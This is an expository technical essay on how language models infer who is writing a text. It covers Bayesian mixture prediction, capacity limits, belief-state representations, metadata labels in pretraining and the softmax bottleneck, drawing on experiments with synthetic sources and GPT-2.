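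There are 259,459,200 codebooks that make a difference to the forecast, so by the bound on the loss from not knowing the author, an ideal predictor loses at most 28 bits by not being told which one applies. Feder and Urbanke computed an average loss of 27.5 bits. The ideal predictor had incurred nearly all of this loss by the end of a sequence. After 1,024 symbols, its excess loss was only 0.0005 bits higher than that of a predictor given the codebook.

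The networks' excess losses at that point, in two training runs each, were as follows.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Excess loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayes without the pair structure | | 0.124 |
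| Informed Bayes | | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the codebook and learns separately what follows each symbol. Four times as much training helped only a little. The text had determined which codebook applied, but the networks' predictions benefited little from this, which is the sign of capacity blending. The case is mild because the networks still adapted to each sequence, though they had to learn its patterns one symbol at a time.

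The eight-layer networks nearly closed the gap, but they were also wider and had 48 times as many parameters as the two-layer ones, so the comparison doesn't show that depth made the difference. The two four-layer networks had the same design and the same amount of training, yet one had almost twice the excess loss of the other. This suggests that which authors a network fails to separate depends partly on the solution it happens to reach in training, and not only on its size.

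Even the eight-layer networks fell short of the exact Bayesian answer partway through a sequence. The gap was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols and only about 0.002 after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke point out that after 256 symbols the ideal predictor gives some codebooks more weight than others but has not narrowed them to one, so its forecast is a complicated average. At the start it can use the prior, and at the end it can use a single codebook. If the same holds for authors, a model's forecasts should be furthest from the ideal when the text has only partly revealed who is writing.

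### Three families at once

In the experiment most like a mixture of authors, each sequence was unlabelled and came from one of three families with equal probability. All three used 64 symbols. In the first, symbols stood for pairs under a fixed codebook. In the second, what followed each symbol was independent of what followed the others. In the third, each sequence had its own set of symbols that tended to appear whatever came before, much as an author's favourite words do.

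After four symbols, the gap to the exact Bayesian answer was 0.020 and 0.019 bits for the two-layer networks, and 0.005 and 0.003 bits for four-layer networks trained on the same sequences. These gaps are small given that each network had to keep three kinds of forecast and weight them correctly.

Over the first four predictions, the two-layer networks lost about 0.21 bits more than a predictor that knew the family. The ideal predictor, which didn't know the family either, lost 0.176 bits more, so more than four fifths of the networks' extra loss was unavoidable uncertainty averaging. The remaining gap is an average across families, and it came almost entirely from the family with favourite symbols, where the networks lost 0.105 and 0.131 bits more than the ideal predictor. On the family with independent habits, they did slightly better than the ideal predictor, which can happen when a predictor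 gives that family too much weight and does worse on others as a result.

Larger networks can learn to use favourite symbols well. Feder and Urbanke looked at positions where a symbol appeared for the first time, so the sequence contained no example of what follows it. In one setting, after 64 symbols, an eight-layer network trained only on this family saved 0.793 bits compared with guessing evenly, against 0.799 for the ideal predictor. A network trained on the family with independent habits guessed almost evenly there, which is correct for that family.

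For some sequences, even unlimited text would not reveal the family, because the second and third families can both produce the same transition table. This doesn't make predictions worse, since both families give the same predictions once the table is known. Likewise, a language model needs to tell two authors apart only if they would go on to write different things.

### A wrong source that no amount of text corrects

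The same setup shows what happens when the true source is missing from the candidates. Feder and Urbanke took a network trained on pairs with a fixed codebook and tested it on sequences in which they had shuffled the 64 symbols. Neither the network nor the Bayesian predictor received any warning. Both went on reading each symbol as its old pair $(U,V)$, and under that reading the two items no longer change independently. If $U'$ and $V'$ are the next two items, the excess loss that remains after unlimited text is

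$$H(U'\mid U)+H(V'\mid V)-H(U',V'\mid U,V),$$

where $H$ is the average loss of the best possible forecast from the information after the bar. The first two terms are the loss from forecasting the items separately, and the third is the loss from forecasting them jointly.

In the harder of two settings, this formula gives 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the measured values were 2.299 for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the two-layer network. The same network's value was 0.066 when the symbols had their usual meanings. A forecaster who knew the source would lose 3.1 bits per symbol, and one who gave every symbol equal probability would lose 6. One limited to the old reading would lose at least 5.3 and would therefore miss most of what was predictable about the source.

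The ideal predictor for coins that land on heads 20% or 80% of the time can become very confident in the wrong coin. It multiplies the odds of the 20% coin by 4 for each tail and divides them by 4 for each head. If the actual coin lands on heads 40% of the time, 256 flips will typically include about 102 heads and 154 tails, which makes the odds in favour of the 20% coin about $10^{31}$ to 1. The predictor's excess loss settles at 0.151 bits per flip. After 256 flips, the transformer trained on those two coins had an excess loss of 0.130 bits, slightly lower than the ideal predictor's, and the one trained on coins of every bias had 0.003 bits.

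The full forecasts show which wrong source the network converged on, unlike Xie and colleagues' accuracy scores for new concepts. After 1,024 shuffled symbols, the two-layer network's forecasts differed from the Bayesian ones by less than 0.005 bits, so it made nearly the same mistake as an ideal predictor with the same training. This kind of misidentification comes from the range of sources in training, and neither a larger network nor a longer prompt removes it.

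### When the source changes midway

Feder and Urbanke also changed the source partway through a sequence, which never happened in training. In the version with pairs, they replaced one or both transition tables after 256 symbols. An ideal predictor that expects a constant source treats the old symbols as evidence about the new tables. Because it handles the two items separately, two new tables should add exactly twice as much to its loss as one. In the harder setting, 768 symbols after the change, one new table added 0.173 bits per symbol to the network's loss and two added 0.350. The old symbols were still distorting the network's forecast, even though it had by then seen three times as many symbols from the new source.

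How the evidence combines depends on the prior. Suppose a coin lands on heads 20% of the time for 128 flips and 80% of the time for the next 128, giving about 128 heads in 256 flips. A predictor with a uniform prior over all biases then forecasts 0.5, which matches neither bias and loses about 0.28 bits per flip compared with forecasting the true bias. For a predictor whose prior includes only the 20% and 80% biases, the odds between the two are, on average, just back to even, and its forecast is about to switch to 80%. When the change came after 64 flips instead, the two-bias predictor had fully recovered by flip 256, while the uniform-prior predictor was still losing about 0.08 bits per flip. The two transformers followed the same pattern.

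Feder and Urbanke suggest that language models will adapt just as slowly when their text shifts. That is probably too pessimistic, because Llama 3.1 heavily discounted old coin flips in Gupta and colleagues' test. Slow adaptation was correct for the networks here, which had only seen constant sources.

### Regression to the mean

A predictor with a uniform prior over the coin's bias gives the next flip a probability of $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ of being heads after $n$ flips with $n_1$ heads. If the first two flips are heads, this probability is 3/4 rather than 1. This pull of an individual estimate toward the population average is called *regression to the mean*.

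The same thing happens with any trait that varies between authors. Let $t^2$ be the variance of the trait across authors and $s^2$ the variance of a single observation around its author's true value. After $n$ observations, the best estimate gives the author's own average a weight of

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+s^2/n}$$

and gives the rest of the weight to the population average. With $t^2=1$ and $s^2=4$, the author's own average gets half the weight after 4 observations and 0.9 after 36. (The rule for coins is a special case. There $s^2$ averages 1/6 and $t^2$ is 1/12, so the weight is $n/(n+2)$.)

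This formula minimizes the average squared error, but its estimates are less accurate for unusual authors. After 4 observations, an author 3 units above the population average will get an estimate only 1.5 units above it on average, while the estimate for a typical author barely shifts. A model that makes unusual writers sound more ordinary after a short sample may therefore be behaving correctly. This pull toward the average weakens as the sample grows, which distinguishes it from capacity blending. A model that still gives the population average half the weight after 36 observations is using the evidence as though it had only 4.

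### A list of sources or a general rule

The formula suits a population in which any value of a trait is possible. If the only candidates are a few known authors, the estimate should jump to one of them instead, as it did for the predictor with only two candidate coins. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied which of these approaches a transformer learns.

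In one of their three settings, each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, each with its own proportions of different kinds of ball. A memorizing predictor stores the proportions of all $D$ urns and infers which urn the balls came from. A generalizing predictor, which stores no urns, estimates the proportions from the balls so far, pulled toward the average. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training urns but misidentifies a new urn as one of them or a mixture of them, while the generalizing predictor works for any urn.

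With few urns the networks behaved like the list, and with many they behaved like the rule. In between, they learned the rule first and moved to the list as training went on, so more training made them worse at predicting new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade between loss and complexity. After $N$ training steps, they put the log odds of the list over the rule at

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{list}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{rule}}^{\beta}\right).$$

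Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the list's average loss is on the training urns, and $K$ is the complexity of each predictor, estimated by compressing its code and data. The first term grows with training, while the second is a fixed penalty, larger for longer lists. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed before the list was favored.

The researchers fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the networks' outputs. In the urn setting, the formula's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' forecasts, including at stages of training and values of $D$ left out of the fit.

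The formula combines the two predictors' forecasts in proportions that depend on training but not on the sequence being read. An ideal predictor would also use the sequence, since a few hundred balls can show that an urn is not on the list. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from training urns, which would rarely suggest that the urn was not on the list. The good fit therefore doesn't show whether the networks' weighting changes when a sequence does suggest this.

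Wider networks memorized longer lists. In the formula, $\beta$ fell exponentially with the width of the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Because $\beta$ is a fitted number, this relationship describes the effect of width more than it explains it. It does suggest that a wider network can distinguish more of the authors in its training data, but may also more readily mistake a new author for one of them.

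Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined two-layer networks trained on a fixed set of transition tables. When the networks memorized the tables, the first layer gathered pairs of neighbouring symbols, the second pooled them into a summary of which table was in use, and the last part of the network turned that summary into a prediction. When the networks generalized, they instead found earlier occurrences of the current symbol and copied how often each symbol had followed it. Identifying a known table takes less text than estimating a new one, but the network has to store all the tables in its weights.

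Gibson and colleagues found evidence that, above a certain number of tables, a network would keep generalizing however long it trained. Their analysis suggests that a network above this limit cannot reliably store and retrieve any of the tables, rather than keeping some and losing the rest. This differs from losing rare authors first. Wurgaft and colleagues chose an urn at random for every sequence, so their experiments also leave open whether networks lose rare authors first. A direct test would need some sources to appear much more often than others.

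### Beliefs inside the network

All of these comparisons use the network's output. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior itself in the internal state. They used hidden Markov models, for which an ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the row of these probabilities and $T^{(x)}$ contains the chances of emitting symbol $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then the probabilities after seeing $x$ are

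$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

When a process has three hidden states, each belief about the current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one such process, the beliefs that can arise from different sequences form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on only the symbols from this process. They then fitted a linear map from the residual stream (the list of 64 numbers that the network's layers read and add to) to the ideal predictor's probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

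On a second process, the network tracked more than the next symbol. This process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same forecast for the next symbol but different ones further ahead. The distances between the network's internal representations matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) far better than they matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts ($R^2=0.31$). For this process, the beliefs were readable only from all the layers together. A network can thus keep two authors apart internally while its forecasts for the next word are identical. Someone who compared only the forecasts at one position could wrongly conclude that the network had merged the two authors.

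Shai and colleagues suggest treating different users in the training data as separate components of one large process, so that a model has to infer both who is writing and what state that person's text is in. They did not test this, and the processes they studied had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, the number of possible states would far exceed the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so a model would have to compress its belief about them. Capacity blending would then be the loss of differences between authors in that compression.

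A model could compress its belief about the author by keeping a separate belief about each trait. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes earlier work in which several hidden processes shaped a text at once and a transformer kept a belief about each in nearly perpendicular directions. For ten yes-or-no traits, a full belief over all combinations takes 1,023 numbers, whereas ten separate beliefs take 10. But separate beliefs ignore correlations between traits, so if the traits are correlated, the model will give weight to combinations that hardly any author has.

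Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is still thin. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a search for such structures in a language model and describes its findings as preliminary. Only one group of internal features supported the interpretation both in prediction tests and when the features were deliberately changed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this line of work to large models.

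### What attention can compute

The exact update processes a text one symbol at a time, with each belief depending on the one before. A transformer's attention layers instead combine information from all earlier positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses the same family of three-state processes to work out how a one-layer network handles this difference.

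They found that attention starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each earlier symbol, as if that symbol were the only evidence. In one setting, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 at each step and emits that state's favourite symbol with probability 0.6. The correction for a symbol is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. After a long run of the same symbol, adding the corrections to the prior gives the matching state a probability of 0.93, while the exact answer is 0.82. The sum is too high because the symbols in a run provide overlapping evidence, which the separate corrections count more than once. The feed-forward layer that follows adjusts the result to closely match the exact beliefs.

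Other processes need more than this correction. If the process always leaves its current state, a symbol that suggests state 1 now is evidence against state 1 at the next step and weak evidence for it at the step after that. The corrections must therefore alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. In Piotrowski and colleagues' experiments, networks with a single attention head, which computes one set of weights, recovered only part of the belief structure and predicted worse. With two heads, one head supplied the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the network's beliefs closely matched the exact ones.

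Attention can infer the author more easily when one person writes the whole text. The log odds between two candidates are then a sum over the tokens, and old evidence keeps its weight and sign. In a dialogue, the network also has to track whose turn it is, because evidence that a speaker wrote one line may count against that speaker having written the next.

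## Grammars with and without source labels

The networks described so far had to infer the source of each training text from the text itself. Developers could instead state the source at the top, as a web address, a chess player's rating or an author's name. These labels should make it easier for a model to learn what each source is like. They might not help it recognize the source of unlabeled text, and one experiment suggests they can make it worse at this.

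### Thirty-two grammars

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial grammars as its sources. A text starts as a single symbol. At each of five levels, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so the finished text has between 32 and 243 tokens. Each level has two alternative sets of rules, and a separate random choice for each text decides which set applies. This gives 32 possible grammars, and the five choices form the text's label.

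They trained four versions of a 12-layer transformer. One was trained without labels. The other three had labels on half of their training texts, down to a depth of one, three or five levels, with blank tokens in place of any missing labels. The loss covered only the text, so no model was trained to predict labels.

When the test texts had no labels, all four models had practically the same average loss. Adding the labels lowered the loss of the labelled models considerably, so these models had learned to use the labels.

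To test whether the models could recognize a grammar unaided, Higuchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the label from a model's internal state. After five tokens, the classifiers performed at about chance on the models with labels of depth three or five and notably better on the unlabelled model. By 50 or 100 tokens, most of this gap had disappeared.

They then gave each model the first few tokens of a real text, let it write the rest, and checked whether the grammar rules could have produced the result. The table shows the share of texts that passed.

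| Labels in training | 1 token | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One level | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three levels | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Five levels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With five-token prompts, the models with deep labels failed almost completely. With 25 tokens, every labelled model did at least as well as the unlabelled one.

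The check pools both sets of rules at every level, so a text that switches between them can pass even if none of the 32 grammars would produce it. The passing texts may include such blends of several grammars. The failing texts are not blends of this kind, because they break even the pooled rules.

### Why the loss didn't show it

As with Xie and colleagues' documents, average loss can barely show a problem of this kind. Knowing which of the 32 grammars applies lowers an ideal predictor's total loss by at most 5 bits per text, or about 0.05 bits per token in a 100-token text.

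Comparing the loss position by position didn't help distinguish the models either. At position 10, the loss was 0.7244 for the unlabelled model and 0.7248 for the models with labels of depth three and five.

This agreement is puzzling if the models generated text by sampling from their forecasts. The depth-three model passed 88% of the time after ten real tokens but only 7% of the time after five, so it must usually have made its mistakes in the next few tokens it generated. If its forecasts often led to bad tokens, its loss should be visibly higher.

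A likely explanation is that the models always wrote their most probable token. A tiny change in the forecast can then change which token is most probable and ruin the rest of the text. The one-token results also point to this, since the depth-one model scored 0.200 with a spread of 0.400, exactly what one complete success and four complete failures would give. Such all-or-nothing results are natural when the same prompt always produces the same text. If so, the scores of 0.07 and 0.00 reflect a real failure in writing but exaggerate how bad the forecasts were.

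### Recognizing a source and using its name

Higuchi and colleagues explain their results by splitting the mixture prediction into two parts, recognizing the source and forecasting the next word for a known source. A model without labels has to learn both together. When a label stands at the top of a text, the model only has to forecast, so labelled texts make forecasting easier to learn but provide no training in recognition. The better forecasts help with long prompts, where the source is easy to recognize, but recognition is the hard part when prompts are short.

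The depth-one results fit this account. Those labels reveal only the top level, so the model still has to infer the other four from every text, and its scores after five tokens hardly changed. But even the model with full labels had to infer the grammar for half its training texts. Training an unlabelled model on half as many texts would show whether less training in recognition is enough to explain the collapse.

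The labelled models' errors don't look like capacity blending, since supplying the label improved their forecasts. The models could represent the grammars separately but were slow to recognize them. Confident misidentification also seems unlikely to be the main problem, because labels didn't significantly change how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. But that comparison averaged over all tokens, so it could have missed overconfidence in the first few.

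A model that receives the source as a separate input doesn't need to infer it from the prompt, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, a few Reddit-like sentences in the prompt can shift the model's posterior and make it write like Reddit. Castillo and colleagues also train their model to predict the features of the next stretch of text, so it can supply its own labels when the user gives none.

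### Web addresses as labels

A web page's address is an obvious source label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address above each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks without any addresses in the prompts. A standard model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. As with the grammars, the labels didn't improve the loss on ordinary text, where perplexity was 13.3 for the model trained with labels and 13.2 for the standard model.

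When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses throughout training instead of dropping them for the final stretch, the average on ordinary prompts fell to 50.3%. Part of that drop may have a simpler cause than poor recognition, since this model had never been trained on a document that began without an address.

Replacing each address with a meaningless string of characters worked just as well, with an average of 56.7%. The benefit therefore came from knowing which documents belonged together, and an anonymous number for each author might work equally well. Coarser labels helped less: keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

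The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once and a later group could not reproduce the benefit with the same schedule. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. With Gao and colleagues' schedule, the average score was 46.7%, the same as for standard training. When they instead used full page addresses and mixed in 10% of unlabelled documents throughout, the average rose from 46.7% to 47.8% with five worked examples in the prompt, and from 46.7% to 46.9% with none.

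Fan and colleagues connect this to the grammar experiment, where labels also helped only with longer prompts. The two results are only loosely comparable. Worked examples give the model more text from which to recognize a source, but they also show it what form the answer should take. And labels did no overall harm on the short prompts here, whereas deep labels in the grammar experiment did severe harm.

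### Predicting the label

A model that sees the source label at the top of a document may not need to learn to recognize the source. One remedy is to put the label at the end and train the model to predict it. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Beyond URLs*, using detailed descriptions of each document's topic and format as labels. After 80 billion tokens, their model matched one trained the standard way on 100 billion. Detailed labels at the top also helped, but coarse ones made no noticeable difference.

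*Beyond URLs* also tested whether a classifier could tell from a model's internal state which of 13 *Guardian* journalists wrote an article, using at most its first 100 tokens. The model trained without labels had the lowest accuracy, as it did for topic and quality. This seems to contradict the grammar result, but the gap in that result had largely closed by 100 tokens. The classifiers also differed, since those in *Beyond URLs* could pick up patterns that a linear one would miss. Testing the same models on the first five or ten words of an article would be a better comparison.

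The label's position determines what the model learns from predicting it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters whose training documents began with labels for their content type, language, domain and source. The model was trained to predict these labels for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, and afterwards received them only as context. Predicting a label that comes before the text teaches the model how common each kind of source is, but doesn't directly train it to recognize the source from the writing.

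Labels can also help after training, when a user supplies one. Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, labelled documents by source, type of content and how quickly the information goes out of date. On questions whose popular answers are often false, adding a suitable label to the prompt raised the model's score from 36.6% to 40.4%. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that training on news with geographic labels gives a modest but consistent benefit over supplying the labels only at test time.

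### How much a model can store about each source

Labels also affect how much a model retains from each source. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people, whose birthdays, employers and other details they chose at random. A model could not infer these details from general knowledge, so they could calculate how many bits it had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when it appeared 100 times.

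Each biography contained about 48 bits of information besides the name. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store roughly 4 million people after 1,000 repetitions or 2 million after 100.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They counted everything the model retained about random sequences of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts and checked that models could largely recall them when questioned, so the two figures measure different things.

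Useful facts usually make up only part of the training data. When Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven eighths of the tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, the amount the model stored about the original people fell by a factor of up to 20, even though each fact about them still appeared 100 times. In the example above, that would leave about 100,000 people instead of 2 million. More repetition helped slowly. Even after 1,000 repetitions, the model stored less, by a factor of 1.3, than it had after 100 repetitions without the extra biographies.

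Most of the people in the extra biographies appeared once or not at all, and the model learned almost nothing about them, so the biographies did not simply fill up its memory. Extra text that described the same 1,000 people repeatedly did no harm. The damage probably came from training on facts that never appeared again, in biographies that looked just like the useful ones.

When Allen-Zhu and Li labeled every useful biography with one special token at its start, the loss in stored knowledge shrank from 20-fold to twofold. With the token and 300 repetitions, the model stored as much as it had after 100 repetitions without the extra text. The model had to learn for itself that the token marked useful facts, and it could do so only because the facts after the token were repeated.

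How well a model learns a rare author depends on the author's share of the training data as well as the number of repetitions, because predicting that author's text better barely lowers the average loss. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) proves that this can produce a threshold when sources compete for a model's limited capacity. Below a certain share of the data, or a certain model size, the model gets the lowest average loss by learning nothing from a source full of facts and using its capacity on other data.

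This suggests that a model could lose a rare author's distinctive knowledge abruptly as it gets smaller, although habits shared with other authors should survive. One remedy in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* is to discard part of the rare source at random. If the source's share of training stays the same, the model sees each remaining document more often and learns some of the source well instead of almost none of it.

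## An output layer that cannot favour two alternatives at once

A model could correctly recognize the possible authors, have room to store all of them, and still get the next word wrong, because the last step of the network restricts the predictions it can produce.

### From one vector to a forecast

By the last step, a transformer has summarized the text so far in a list of $d$ numbers, the *hidden vector* $h$. It also has a vector $w_x$ of the same length for each word $x$ in its vocabulary (strictly, for each token). Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product, $h\cdot w_x$, which is the word's score or *logit*. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into probabilities:

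$$p(x)=\frac{e^{h\cdot w_x}}{\sum_{x'}e^{h\cdot w_{x'}}}.$$

The hidden vector changes with each context, but *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) points out that the word vectors stay the same.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) treats all of a model's forecasts as a table of log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each word. Each entry is $h\cdot w_x$ minus a number that depends only on the row. The *rank* of a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. The dot products form a table of rank at most $d$, and the subtraction can raise the rank by at most 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has rank above $d+1$, some of the model's forecasts must be wrong, however good the rest of the network is.

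This limit is called the *softmax bottleneck*. At the time, hidden vectors had a few hundred entries, while vocabularies could reach 100,000 words. Yang and colleagues conjectured that natural language needs a rank far above $d$, but they could not check this directly because nobody knows the true probabilities.

### King or woman

The rank bound doesn't tell us which forecasts go wrong. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, identified one kind, in which the likely next words are far apart in meaning and other words lie between them. Their main example relies on the tendency of word vectors to follow analogies, so that king differs from queen in roughly the way that man differs from woman. Suppose that this holds exactly:

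$$w_{\text{king}}+w_{\text{woman}}=w_{\text{queen}}+w_{\text{man}}.$$

Taking the dot product of both sides with $h$ and exponentiating gives

$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman})=p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man}),$$

because the softmax denominator appears twice on each side and cancels.

Suppose two authors are equally likely, and one would write "king" next and the other "woman". The mixture prediction gives each word probability 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit. The output layer cannot produce this prediction, because the left side of the equation would be 1/4 and the right side 0.

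To find the best it can do, call the shared product $s$. Two positive numbers with product $s$ add up to at least $2\sqrt{s}$, so the four probabilities add up to at least $4\sqrt{s}$. They cannot exceed 1 in total, so $s$ is at most 1/16. The average loss is therefore

$$-\tfrac12\log_2 p(\text{king})-\tfrac12\log_2 p(\text{woman})=-\tfrac12\log_2 s\;\ge\;2\text{ bits}.$$

The layer reaches 2 bits only by giving each of the four words probability 0.25. This puts half the probability on "queen" and "man", which neither author would use.

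The equation between the products holds exactly when the word is determined by two independent choices, one between royal and common and one between male and female. The layer can set the odds for each choice but cannot link them. This is the same mistake as "Harry Wars", but within a single word. If the posterior probability of the "king" author is $a$, the layer's best forecast is $a^2$ for "king", $(1-a)^2$ for "woman" and $a(1-a)$ each for "queen" and "man". Its loss is exactly twice the ideal predictor's. With $a=0.9$, "queen" and "man" get 0.09 each, and the loss is 0.94 bits instead of 0.47.

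As $a$ approaches 1, the error disappears, so the layer can represent either author alone. It can also split its forecast between "king" and "queen", which share a trait. The error arises only when the forecast is split between opposite corners of the parallelogram.

The limit therefore interferes with uncertainty averaging and complicates the test of naming the author. Supplying the name would correct the forecast here, which normally suggests that the model had failed to recognize the author, but this model had correctly recognized both candidates. Probability on words that no candidate would write is a better sign of a faulty average, because a correct average gives those words none.

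### Mixing after the softmax

Yang and colleagues proposed a remedy, the *mixture of softmaxes*. The network computes $K$ hidden vectors for each context, along with weights $\pi_k$ that add up to 1, and averages the resulting probabilities:

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\frac{e^{h_k\cdot w_x}}{\sum_{x'}e^{h_k\cdot w_{x'}}}.$$

With two hidden vectors, one can favour "king" and the other "woman", and equal weights bring the loss back to 1 bit. The formula has the same form as the mixture prediction, although nothing in training makes each softmax correspond to an author.

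The averaging has to come after the softmax, because averaging the hidden vectors first produces a single hidden vector with the same limit as before. If one vector favours "king" and the other favours "woman" equally strongly, their average gives all four words the same score.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) points out that, for mixtures of sources in general, applying a softmax to a plain weighted average usually gives the wrong mixture. Additional layers could correct this by computing the logarithm of each averaged probability, but that helps only if the output layer can produce the required scores, which the king and woman equation rules out.

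On the Penn Treebank, a standard test at the time, the mixture of softmaxes lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Yang and colleagues attributed the improvement to the higher rank. *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* later disputed that higher rank is closely correlated with better performance. *on'ona* (2026), which proposes another mixed output layer, gives a small worked example that exceeds the single-softmax bound but cautions that the example doesn't establish why the layer improves results.

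### Tests on GPT-2

Chang and McCallum illustrate the problem with a jester who debates whether to bow to the woman or the king first. In their example, GPT-2 predicts the jester's choice with probabilities of 0.70 for "king", 0.15 for "queen", 0.05 for "woman" and 0.02 for "man". With several hidden vectors, the probabilities are 0.50 for "king" and 0.40 for "woman".

GPT-2's preference for "queen" over "woman" fits the theory, but the exact equation doesn't hold here. The product of the probabilities of "king" and "woman" is about 12 times the product for "queen" and "man". With that ratio, a forecast could give "king" and "woman" about 0.39 each, so the parallelogram alone doesn't explain why "woman" got only 0.05.

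For a larger test, they wrote sentences that offer a choice between two words from an analogy and trained GPT-2 Small further on them. They kept the word vectors fixed and tested on new pairs. On validation sentences with opposite corners of the analogy, such as Paris and Germany, using three softmaxes instead of one lowered perplexity from 2.30 to 1.75, a 0.39-bit reduction in loss. For adjacent corners, such as Paris and France, the reduction was 0.17 bits.

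The saving was larger for opposite corners, as the geometry predicts. But for the test pairs of family words, which include king and woman, it was only about 0.07 bits for both kinds of pair. The effect was much clearer for capitals and countries.

On ordinary web text, using three softmaxes instead of one lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity only from 18.72 to 18.63, or 0.007 bits per token, and made each batch take 55% longer. Chang and McCallum's own version, which uses more of the network's internal state and treats parts of the vocabulary separately, reached 18.29. Its advantage over the single softmax was three times as large in contexts where it produced several peaks as in other contexts. But these made up only 10% of contexts and account for about a quarter of the total improvement, so most of the gain must have come from something other than separating distant alternatives.

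### When the equation holds only roughly

Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the word vectors miss the exact equation, $w_{\text{king}}+w_{\text{woman}}-w_{\text{queen}}-w_{\text{man}}$. Then

$$\frac{p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman})}{p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})}=e^{\,h\cdot\varepsilon}.$$

If "king" is as probable as "woman", and "queen" is as probable as "man", the wrong pair receives $1/(1+e^{h\cdot\varepsilon/2})$ of the four words' total probability. At GPT-2's ratio of 12, this share is 23%. It falls below 1% only when $h\cdot\varepsilon$ exceeds 9.2.

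Chang and McCallum give an example in which $h$ has length 20 and $\varepsilon$ has length 0.01. The dot product is then at most 0.2, and at least 47% still falls on the wrong words. An $\varepsilon$ of length 0.46 could reduce this to 1%, but only if $h$ pointed exactly in the direction of $\varepsilon$. $h$ also has to keep every other word in the vocabulary improbable.

Wider hidden vectors make these coincidences easier to avoid. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) calculated that $2k$ dimensions would be enough to favour any $k$ words equally over all the others, if training could place the word and hidden vectors freely. Four dimensions would be enough for any two words, and 4,096 for any 2,048. Under more realistic assumptions, the number they calculated is larger by a logarithmic factor.

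The layer can favour two words equally over the rest when they are joined by an edge of the surface wrapped tightly around all the word vectors. The diagonal of a parallelogram is never an edge, so the layer cannot favour two words at opposite corners of one in this way. In four dimensions, though, any number of points can be arranged so that an edge joins every pair.

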